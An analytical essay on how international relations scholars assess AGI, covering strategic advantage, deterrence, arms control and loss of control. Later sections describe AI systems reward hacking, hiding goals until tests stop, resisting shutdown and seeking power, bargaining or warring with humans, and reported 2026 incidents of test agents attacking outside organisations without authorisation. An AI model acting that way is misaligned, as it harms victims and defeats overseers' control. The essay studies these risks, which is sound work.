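A journal referee can require an author to answer objections before publication. Mitre's wonder weapon disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks, but the enemy might retaliate with missiles, and a specialist on deterrence would have asked how the attack stopped those too. Under his second problem, Mitre cites Horowitz's research to argue that adopting a technology can matter more than inventing it first. That weakens his first problem, which depends on a decisive first-mover advantage. He could reconcile the two, perhaps by saying which kinds of AGI capability would be hard to copy, but short testimony doesn't require him to.

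Outside referees also depend less on the author's employer. A reviewer inside a think tank may know the author well, rely on the same donors and worry about a deadline. A journal referee is usually anonymous to the author and loses nothing if the paper is rejected. This independence can lead to honest reports, but also to careless or hostile ones.

IR referees would have been less help with Aschenbrenner's calculations, which few of them could judge. RAND's teams include technologists as well as political scientists, so its internal reviewers may be better placed than a typical journal's referees to check a claim about both computing and war. Public replies also partly substituted for refereeing. Arnold's objection was signed and public, and Hendrycks answered it. But it came months after the strategy had reached its readers, and Hendrycks and his co-authors did not have to revise the strategy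 in response.

*Foreign Affairs* essays are also harder for scholars to build on because the magazine prints them without footnotes. Readers who doubt Horowitz and Kahn's account of China's progress in adopting AI have to find the evidence on their own.

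## How IR scholars answered the claim of decisive advantage

Unlike magazine essays, the papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned in 2025 have footnotes, and some build on work from the core journals. James Fearon, now at Stanford, wrote the 1995 article in *International Organization* that is the starting point for much research on the causes of war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended an argument they had published in the same journal in 2023. The volume, by Kreps and colleagues, also has a chapter by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI who is not an IR scholar. Weisiger published his essay separately that November. The editors chose whom to invite, so the contributors are not a representative sample, but their papers are the closest public evidence of how IR scholars judge the claim of decisive strategic advantage.

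### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's 1995 article examines why states fight when they could settle. War is costly, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win. One reason they may still fight is that the settlement depends on a promise one of them will later want to break. Robert Powell developed this explanation in *International Organization* in 2006. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) cites his article as the standard account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

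In a simple version of the model, two states divide a prize, such as influence over a region. The prize is worth 1 today and 1 in each of *T* later periods, or 1 + *T* altogether. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*. If it waits, that probability falls to *q* because its rival will have grown stronger, for example by building AGI. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by *a* and the rising state's by *b*.

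If the declining state attacks today, it expects (1 + *T*)*p* − *a*. If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1. Later, the rising state could expect *T*(1 − *q*) − *b* from a war, so it will not settle for less than that. This leaves at most *Tq* + *b* for the declining state, which therefore attacks if

(1 + *T*)*p* − *a* > 1 + *Tq* + *b*.

The rising state would happily promise to take less later, but once it is stronger, nothing makes it keep the promise.

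The table shows three cases in which *p* is 0.5 and *T* is 4.

| *q* | *a* and *b* | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 each | 2.4 | 2.7 | Waits |
| 0.05 | 0.1 each | 2.4 | 1.3 | Attacks |
| 0.05 | 2 each | 0.5 | 3.2 | Waits |

People who believe in decisive strategic advantage think AGI would bring *q* close to zero. If both sides would lose little in a war, as in the first two rows, the declining state attacks whenever it expects *q* to fall below about 0.33. If each side would lose the equivalent of two periods of the prize, the declining state never attacks, even if *q* falls to zero. The rising state's potential losses also make the declining state safer later, because the rising state will concede something to avoid a war. So the dispute about AGI is mainly about how far *q* would fall and how much each side would lose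 by fighting.

AGI might also lower the rising state's costs in a later war, because a state that could destroy all of its rival's missiles would have little to fear from fighting. If *q* is 0.05 and those costs fall to zero, waiting is worth only 1.2 to the declining state, which attacks if war today would cost it less than 1.3. The model also counts losing the prize as zero. A government that expects a rival to destroy it may consider that outcome much worse and accept a more costly war.

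### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

Fearon's argument is largely about the costs, though his chapter does not use the model. Following Schelling, he says that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a major power unless another one protected it, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state may therefore win a crisis if it cares more about the issue.

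On this view, AGI could end nuclear deterrence only if it let a state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or stop nearly all of those launched in reply. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. If the strike involved 1,000 independent, essential steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If AGI raised the reliability of each step to 99.99 per cent, the strike would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because a real attacker would build in backups, but without a test the attacker would also not know how reliable each step was.

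The defender can make the problem harder in many ways. It can build decoys, and if its submarines became visible at sea, it could move them to a large lake such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't reach them. Fearon also draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike. Governments could make even temporary disruption harder by isolating the systems from outside networks and using printed code tables.

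Missile defence faces similar difficulties. The other side could use missiles that change course at random, or smuggle small bombs into the country as gangs smuggle drugs. Fearon does not claim these responses would be safe. For example, a government worried about interference might program its missiles so that nobody could contact them after launch. He also thinks AGI could help a state take less important territory, and that China might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he is more worried about individuals and small groups who might use AGI to make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys public trust.

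Fearon makes a good case that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but most countries have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers might also suffer a different kind of defeat, like North Korea's. Its weapons protect its government from invasion, but they have not made the country rich or given it much influence over world affairs. If AGI made one economy grow many times faster than the others, rival nuclear powers might end up in a similar position. The leading state would not have a decisive strategic advantage, but governments in Beijing or Washington might still take large risks to avoid falling that far behind.

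The defender also needs time to move its submarines or build decoys, and Fearon admits that speed would depend on politics and organisation. But he expects disagreements over thousands of decisions to delay procurement and production, which would slow the attacker as well. The defender may therefore have enough time, especially since many of its countermeasures need no new technology.

### Reasoning about a superintelligence

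Fearon also objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. He compares it to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone proposes isolating nuclear command systems from the internet, for instance, someone else can reply that AGI would brainwash the officers who run them. Fearon's only answer is that people might then have worse problems than nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is usually defined as something that "vastly exceeds" human capabilities. Fearon regards this definition as a placeholder and doubts that anyone can usefully define something that people can't currently conceive of.

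He suggests asking instead what a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light, or know which route a general had chosen by a private coin toss before the order went out. It could not reliably predict whether two countries will go to war in a given year, because too many unseen events affect the outcome. It also could not settle which distribution of health care is fairest, because that depends on what people value.

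Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable. Viruses were once hard to imagine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Drawing on an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, they suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The gorillas might correctly conclude that no human could outwrestle them, but fail to consider rifles.

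This is a good reply to Fearon's firm conclusion that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution, because he considered only the attacks and countermeasures that people have thought of. But it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is likely. If humans can't tell what a superintelligence could do, nobody can estimate *q* with any confidence, including those who expect it to be near zero. Rendall and colleagues accept that the effects on international relations are very hard to predict.

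Both sides also oppose a race. Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, trying to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. On that premise, he says, the rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere. Rendall and colleagues take the premise much more seriously than he does, but they recommend safety research and cooperation with China instead of destroying the work.

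### Weisiger on genius and speed

AGI would certainly make decisions faster than people and might make better ones, but Weisiger argues that neither advantage would matter as much in war as one might expect. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two roads, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. The cleverest possible defender would still block the wrong road half the time. The first military AGIs might also have blind spots, as current AI systems do, and a determined enemy would look for them.

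Speed would give an army advantages, such as the ability to overwhelm local defences with swarms of drones. But armies adapt to new threats, as both sides in Ukraine have done by responding to drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that gave one side a clear advantage would become the other side's main target. The army using it would need a constant supply of replacements, and how fast its factories could deliver them would limit what AGI could do. Weisiger adds that systems well short of AGI will provide many of the benefits of speed, which leaves fewer for AGI itself to contribute.

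Victory in battle might not bring political control either. The United States failed to install the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military power. AGI might write better propaganda, but it may be that no message can persuade people to act against their core interests, and people might resist more if they suspected that a machine had written it. Weisiger even doubts that a state with a reliable monopoly on nuclear weapons could win its everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

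Some of these limits depend on other limits that AGI might change. An AGI that also ran the factories might replace lost drones much faster. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq show how hard it is to govern an occupied country, but a state might dominate others through threats without occupying them. Weisiger's evidence therefore supports the claim that conquest would remain difficult more strongly than it rules out other forms of control.

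### Racing and stability

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments expect it but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more open development would shorten this period. AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes, for instance by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

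Kreps assumes that governments could track one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that code is easier to hide than missiles and that China, for example, might prefer secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy on all sides, which would prevent the monitoring her argument depends on.

Her proposal would help most with wars that begin because two states misjudge each other. In the model, they might disagree about *p* or *q*, and published tests could bring their estimates closer. But a war caused by a shift in power can start without any such disagreement. If reliable tests showed that *q* was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, the declining state would have a stronger reason to attack immediately. Openness therefore makes peace more likely if it shows that AGI is less powerful than rivals feared, but could make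 war more likely if it confirms their fears.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors save time by taking less care. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Companies now give outside experts days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for months. Brundage grants that better testing procedures explain part of this change, but notes that companies still release products with faults they could easily have found.

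He fears that governments will behave the same way. In what he calls a flash war, automated weapons on two sides would respond to each other so quickly that fighting would escalate before any leader understood it. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. Brundage also thinks a government might attack if it believed that a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, officials had years to develop hotlines and rules for managing crises, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

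Brundage's evidence is mostly about companies, and it supports the claim that competition makes them less careful. It applies less well to war, because a government can't withdraw a missile strike the way a company can withdraw a faulty product. Officials might therefore be more cautious than executives, though Brundage would answer that what they stand to lose by waiting will come to seem intolerable.

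### What rivals would have to believe

Most IR scholars would call Brundage's "preemptive war" a preventive one. Karl Mueller, in a chapter on deterring such attacks, explains that a state acts preemptively when it strikes just before an expected attack. International law may permit preemptive attacks but usually not preventive ones.

Mueller argues that AI will cause a war only if it gives a government a motive to attack and deterrence then fails. Both depend on what leaders believe, so *q* in the model is the declining state's own estimate. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that an American company was about to give Washington control of the world, they might attack for the same reasons as if the belief were true. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of a desperate attack.

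He describes three ways a country can try to avoid an attack on its AI programme, and each affects a different part of the model. It can protect its data centres and laboratories, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, *p*. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises the attacker's costs, *a*. Or it can offer reassurance and rewards, such as shared technology, which make waiting more attractive.

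The strategies partly conflict, because a country can't protect its data centres fully and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Threats also work poorly against secret sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. And if the victim threatened only to damage the attacker's AI industry in return, an attacker that was losing the race might accept the exchange. The model covers only all-out war, so it understates how tempting such limited attacks could be.

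Mueller also points out that Chinese leaders may see no need to attack. They could let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. He advises the US government not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, but recognises that companies looking for investors have good reason to exaggerate and are much louder.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the other side's programme. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's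 advanced chips, could also become more dangerous. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon agrees that such fears could be dangerous once a crisis has begun, but he thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely.

Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, write that a rival would fear for its survival only if it believed that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence.

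In the model, these doubts could decide whether the rival attacks. Suppose war would do little damage, and *q* will be 0.05 if all three beliefs are true and stay at 0.5 otherwise. The rival then attacks only if it puts the chance that all three are true above about 39 per cent. If it considers each belief 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 34 per cent and it waits. At 75 per cent each, the combined chance is 42 per cent and it attacks. A little reassurance could therefore prevent a war, although between nuclear powers the expected destruction would usually prevent it anyway.

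Reassurance is difficult for the reason Powell gave. Patell and Guest explain that a promise not to exploit AGI has to remain credible after the country that made it has become far more powerful. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But an aggressive government might accept that damage in return for dominating the world, and American voters might not punish it. Leaders also change, so even if Chinese officials trusted the current president, they would have to consider who might hold office when AGI arrived and whether so much power would change that person's aims.

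Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make it difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate, even if its leaders wanted to. Some of these ways depend on technology that does not yet exist. They conclude that restraint could not fully reassure a rival that was certain of all three beliefs, but might satisfy one that had doubts.

### Whether arms control could work

If two states could agree to limit AI and check that both were complying, *q* might not fall. Vaynman and Volpe think this will rarely be possible. Their 2023 article compared weapon technologies from the past 150 years by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely each technology is used in the economy and the armed forces. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same program might manage deliveries for a shop or for an army, so inspectors would need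 to see its code and data. AI is also used so widely that this access would expose other military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power station and learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies with both problems fall in a dead zone for arms control.

They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring digital watermarks or special chips. They point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries had put their missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while satellite launch rockets stayed above ground.

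A watermark might not help much against a government that wanted to cheat, since the government could leave it off. The cartel would need audits to find unmarked systems, which brings back the problem of secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also state in a note that their proposal requires that the first state to reach AGI not gain a massive advantage and that no leader be able to keep a secret lead for long. So the cartel might reduce suspicion in a world without decisive strategic advantage, but it would not prevent a state from gaining such an advantage.

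Brundage is more hopeful about inspections and proposes a system modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He thinks inspections could work because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and data centres are large enough to see. If countries accounted for how they used most of their chips, they would have little computing power left for secret projects. He admits that knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are used for, and that better algorithms let a cheater achieve more with fewer chips. Vaynman and Volpe call an IAEA-style system fundamentally flawed when applied to the large AI models behind many products. Given this disagreement, it is odd that the volume's editors say its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

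Part of the disagreement is about what an agreement would cover. Vaynman and Volpe are thinking of limits on military uses, which may look the same as civilian ones. Brundage mainly wants safety and security standards for the few most advanced systems. Inspectors could perhaps check those standards without examining every weapon that contains AI.

### Writing without a forecast

Weisiger takes AGI as a premise and so avoids the question of when it will arrive. Fearon gives no date either, and defines AGI broadly enough to include both existing systems and superintelligence. Lindsay's essay for Perry World House disputes the forecasts themselves. Most of the other contributors give a date, as the table shows.

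| Author | When AGI might arrive | How much the argument depends on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | No date | Little, though a sudden arrival could cause panic |
| Weisiger | Declines to judge | Little |
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | Considerably, since she thinks a long wait is dangerous |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Considerably, since he thinks speed is dangerous |
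| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Less than on what leaders believe |
| Vaynman and Volpe | In 5 to 10 years | Little, according to the authors |

An argument that gives no date for AGI can still include other forecasts. Weisiger and Fearon both conclude that states will still be able to protect their nuclear weapons after AGI arrives, which is a prediction about technology. IR scholars are better able to judge this prediction than a date, because they know how navies hide submarines and how governments have responded to new weapons. A referee could examine such an argument step by step without deciding whether AGI was near.

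Brundage avoided relying on the terms AGI and superintelligence because people use them to mean so many things. He instead made a prediction that readers will soon be able to check, that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

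## Why loss of control was harder to place than strategic advantage

The IR scholars who wrote about AGI in 2025, such as Weisiger and the contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, mostly asked what it would do for the state that built it and how rivals would respond. Both questions rest on the assumption that people decide what the AI does. Anyone who writes about loss of control has to give up that assumption, and there is little in IR theory to replace it.

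### The actors in IR theory

Realists treat states as the main actors and assume that each wants at least to survive. A decisive strategic advantage fits this view easily because the state that has it is still the United States or China, only with more power than before. A referee can therefore follow the political argument even if they doubt the claims about the technology.

Other IR scholars study terrorist groups, companies and international organisations, which all consist of people a government can bribe, arrest or threaten. Some also study dangers without a human adversary, such as pandemics. Like a virus, an escaped AI system would belong to no human group, but unlike a virus, it could anticipate what governments will do, as an enemy army can. An editor might not know whether to send a paper about it to a specialist on war or on global health.

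The 2026 opinion piece *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that the whole system of international security assumes that humans control the most dangerous weapons. It calls superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem", a comparison Payne made for military AI in 2018. It demands a ban but does not work out how an uncontrolled system would behave towards states.

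Giving such a system a nationality can make it easier for strategists to discuss. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, imagines that an American AGI takes total control of the country's defences on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours, a Chinese AGI concludes that it is almost certainly under threat and responds, and the two systems wreck nearly all advanced technology. Although nobody controls either system, the story is still about a war between the United States and China.

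### What a referee would have to judge

Referees of a paper on strategic advantage can suppose, for the sake of argument, that AGI does what its owner wants. In a paper on loss of control, whether AGI would do so is the point in dispute, so the paper has to explain some computer science before it discusses politics.

Rendall and colleagues set out the argument about loss of control for IR readers. It concerns alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals that people intend them to have. Engineers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. For example, a system rewarded when customers stop complaining might learn to block complaints. Engineers also can't learn from training why a system behaves as it does. A system that shares its designers' goals and one whose only goal is to pass its tests may behave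 identically until the tests stop, and the most advanced systems can often detect tests.

The next step is an argument from philosophy that a system with the wrong goal might seek power even if it bore people no ill will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. Rendall and colleagues add that the system would not need to be conscious to do this, but concede that experts disagree about how likely such power-seeking is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

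Rendall and colleagues mainly cite computer science conference papers, philosophy journals, books and blogs for this part of their argument. Few IR referees know this literature well enough to say whether the citations support the claims, and some may not think they need to check. Lindsay compares talk of AGI with eschatology, the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world, and quotes executives who expect AGI to cure terrible diseases and let people colonise the galaxy. A referee who agreed with Lindsay would treat loss of control as a belief to explain rather than a danger to analyse. The comparison may help explain why people hold the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

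### Deterrence and the control of armies

Gunitsky looks first to nuclear theory, since political scientists have studied the threat of annihilation for eighty years. He doubts that it applies, because deterrence requires being able to hurt the opponent. John Herz argued in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had broken through the hard shell that had protected states, and Gunitsky compares the result to every country putting itself up as collateral. An escaped AI system has no cities, population or industry to lose, and no voters to answer to.

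Gunitsky argues that threatening to switch off an AI system deters it only if it expects the punishment and values its own continuation. If a copy can run on another server, losing one may not matter to the system, and an agent built for a routine task may have no wish to survive.

He finds a better match in research on civil-military relations, which covers how civilians can control an army strong enough to overthrow them. E-International Relations' *The 'Second Image' and Contemporary Civil-Military Relations* (2025) explains that civilian leaders have legitimacy while the army has the material power. A government can't solve this by keeping its army weak, because a weak army can't defend the country. AI companies face a similar difficulty, because the abilities that make a system useful also make its disobedience dangerous.

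Peter Feaver's book *Armed Servants* treats soldiers as agents who obey or shirk depending on whether they expect civilians to notice and punish disobedience. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, divide the command and keep units from sharing information. Their armies fight worse as a result, but the rulers are less likely to lose power. Gunitsky thinks closed test environments and other AI safety measures work the same way, by limiting what a system can do. He also points out that civilians have to keep working to control an army, and infers that engineers can't solve alignment once and for all.

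The analogy works well for these protective measures but less well for Feaver's theory. If soldiers obey because they fear punishment, and threats don't work on AI, then AI has no such reason to obey. Gunitsky's doubts about deterrence therefore count against part of his alternative. Monitoring would still help, because a company can stop a system it catches misbehaving, but this would not make the system's other copies more obedient.

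Soldiers also have reasons to obey that AI may lack. As a democracy matures, its soldiers are likely to regard civilian supremacy as common sense, according to E-International Relations. They grow up in the society they guard. A general planning a coup has to worry that some of them will refuse to join, whereas copies of one AI system might all make the same choice. The alignment problem is whether training can give AI systems a lasting commitment to human control. The theory describes this problem in familiar terms but doesn't solve it.

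Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, also compared armies with AI systems in the online magazine War on the Rocks. According to an Arabic summary, Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟*, he noted that both can do society great harm, need some freedom to do their jobs and are hard to monitor. But he also said that the constitution binds officers in a way that it doesn't bind an AI system, and that an AI system can't bear moral or legal responsibility for a decision to use force. Lipsky was writing about AI inside an army, where a government has to keep control of both the army and the AI.

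Gunitsky has applied the same body of theory to AI that does obey. He and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could help dictators watch their officials or replace them, so that they no longer had to choose between loyalty and competence. A post about that essay, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, until local governments began to withdraw it. The danger in that argument comes from an ambitious ruler, whom political scientists already know how to study. Gunitsky published his argument about AI that disobeys in his newsletter, though he doesn't say that he offered it to a magazine.

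### Bargaining between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model of Fearon's 1995 article, which is central to international relations, to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. Goldstein published the paper in *AI & Society*, and wrote it partly to connect research on war with research on AI safety.

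Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 1, the AI side would win a war with probability *p*, and war would destroy a share *d* of the resources. The AI side can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the human side (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side expects 0.4. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

The sides may disagree about *p*. If the AI side's estimate exceeds the human estimate by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 here, no division satisfies both. For example, people who were certain of winning would expect 0.8 from a war and offer at most 0.2. An AI side that gave itself more than a 25 per cent chance of winning would then rather fight. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of military victory, there has been no earlier war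 to learn from, and many people will assume that AI will always be docile.

He also expects promises to fail, for the reason Powell gave about rising states. Here humanity is the declining side, and AI could improve in sudden jumps. Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power. For example, if AI systems accepted an off-switch in return for a concession, they would become weaker, and people could then take the concession back.

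Even if war began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too. Schelling argued that human enemies limit their wars with the help of conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and other weapons. AI systems may have no territory or civilians for humans to spare in return, so Goldstein suggests giving them territory. He also proposes capping improvements in AI and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

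An IR referee would recognise almost every step of Goldstein's argument, except that one side is AI. The argument also requires AI systems to act together. Goldstein imagines them beginning with strikes, then pooling money and setting up their own police, though he says a guerrilla war within one country would need less organisation. A larger limitation, which he acknowledges, is that his bargaining model does not apply to systems far stronger than humans. If AI were certain to win but war would still destroy a fifth of the resources, people could bargain for up to that fifth, but they would have nothing to offer if AI could win without any damage. Bargaining theory can therefore describe a struggle with powerful AI, but not one with the superintelligence that worries writers such as those at MIRI.

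*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* does deal with that case, and reaches a less alarming conclusion. In its model, even a greedy superintelligence would often leave people something. If people could move to a rival system, competition would restrain it. If it ruled alone, it would still gain by leaving people enough to keep producing, as a king gains by keeping taxes low enough that farmers will plant again next year. This reasoning depends on people producing something that the system wants. A superintelligence that did every job better than people might gain more by taking their land than by taking a share of what they produce.

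### Republican restraint

Daniel Deudney, an IR theorist at Johns Hopkins University, developed a theory of restraint long before he wrote about AI. His book *Bounding Power* revived an old republican argument that people are unsafe both when nobody rules and when a ruler is unchecked. Its remedy is for the parts of a political system to restrain one another, as the states and branches of government do in the United States. Reviewing the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Inoguchi (2008) called it "a masterly contribution" to the revival of classical political theory in thought about world politics. Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this republican approach to superintelligence in a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly*.

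Republican theory suits the subject because it treats any unchecked power as a threat, whoever holds it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. In republican theory that outcome would be a defeat for Americans, even though a theory about rivalry between states might count it as an American victory.

Checks on power work between parties that can understand and block one another, as when a judge reads a minister's orders and overrules them. Deudney and Singh write, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. If they are right, no constitution could restrain it once it existed. Republican restraint would have to apply earlier, to the companies and governments that might build it, and the problem would become one of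 licences, inspections and treaties. IR scholars know that subject well, but it leaves out most of the difficulty of dealing with a non-human actor.

States would also have a reason to restrain one another. Gunitsky recalls that Sears called the modern condition "survival interdependence", because each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They mention that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In that case one state helped an enemy keep control of its weapons, and an IR scholar could study it without making any claim about AI.

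### The parallel with neorealism

Neorealists such as Waltz explain state behavior more by international anarchy than by what leaders want. Rendall and colleagues say that several arguments for expecting AI to seek power resemble this theory. Waltz assumed that states want to survive because a state that doesn't survive can't pursue any other aim, and an AI system would have a similar reason to avoid being switched off. He also thought that competition punishes states that ignore the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect AI systems that don't put power first to lose influence to those that do.

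Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and AI. People might fear that a system they could still stop would soon become too strong, and the system might expect them to shut it down. Each would have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues cite five works for this idea, and only Ayoub and Payne's 2016 article comes from a strategy journal. The others include a blog post and papers in *AI & Society* and *Foresight*.

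The parallel between states and AI systems is weakest at the start, because states exist in anarchy while an AI system begins under the authority of a company that owns its computers, chooses its training and can stop it. The neorealist argument applies only once the system has escaped or become hard to stop, which sceptics doubt will happen. Competition between AI systems may also favour obedience, because customers don't want software that ignores instructions, although a system that only appeared obedient would sell just as well. And neorealists disagree about how much power is enough. Unlike Mearsheimer, Waltz thought states mainly want to be secure, so even an AI system that behaved like a state might not try to dominate.

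Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence would have strong reasons to resist being switched off, while Gunitsky doubts that AI agents care about surviving. Both could be right. A system whose only goal was to finish its task might let people delete it as long as another copy kept running. It would be hard to deter by threatening any one copy, but it would still resist an attempt to shut down every copy.

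Rendall and colleagues also quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, that would give states a role again. An escaped AI system might send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. IR scholars could analyse how those governments would respond, much as they analyse any weak state offered help by a dangerous ally.

### The incidents of 2026

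Until 2026 this debate had few incidents outside the laboratory to draw on. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July that year, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

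Other organisations disclosed cases too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic said three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at the company in September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a report on a security incident. Rendall and colleagues cite that report, along with reports from OpenAI and METR, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

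These reports are good evidence that AI agents sometimes act without authorisation against targets outside a test, and that large numbers of them can work together. Goldstein's requirement of collective action therefore seems less fanciful now than when he wrote, although attacking one company falls far short of organising a police force. They also show that a developer may be slow to notice such behaviour. OpenAI identified its agents four days after the victim disclosed the attack, which supports the republican preference for outside checks.

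None of the incidents involved superintelligence or a lasting loss of control. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking exercise, and they did something close to their assigned work where they had no permission to do it. Gunitsky writes that they wanted to cheat on the test, while METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be finding out how it was scored. Neither motive is a wish for power or survival. In Feaver's terms the agents shirked, and nothing in these accounts resembles a coup. Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured tests, which are human mistakes, so they may reveal as much about its procedures as about its models.

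### Whether referees now have cases

IR scholars have studied failures of control before. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces to test theories about how organisations handle dangerous technology. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder and shot at it, and a wrongly wired alarm in Wisconsin sent the pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft to their planes. No accidental nuclear war has happened, but Sagan could learn from events that might have led to one. A scholar could study the Hugging Face attack in a similar way and trace who knew what on each day between 11 and 20 July.

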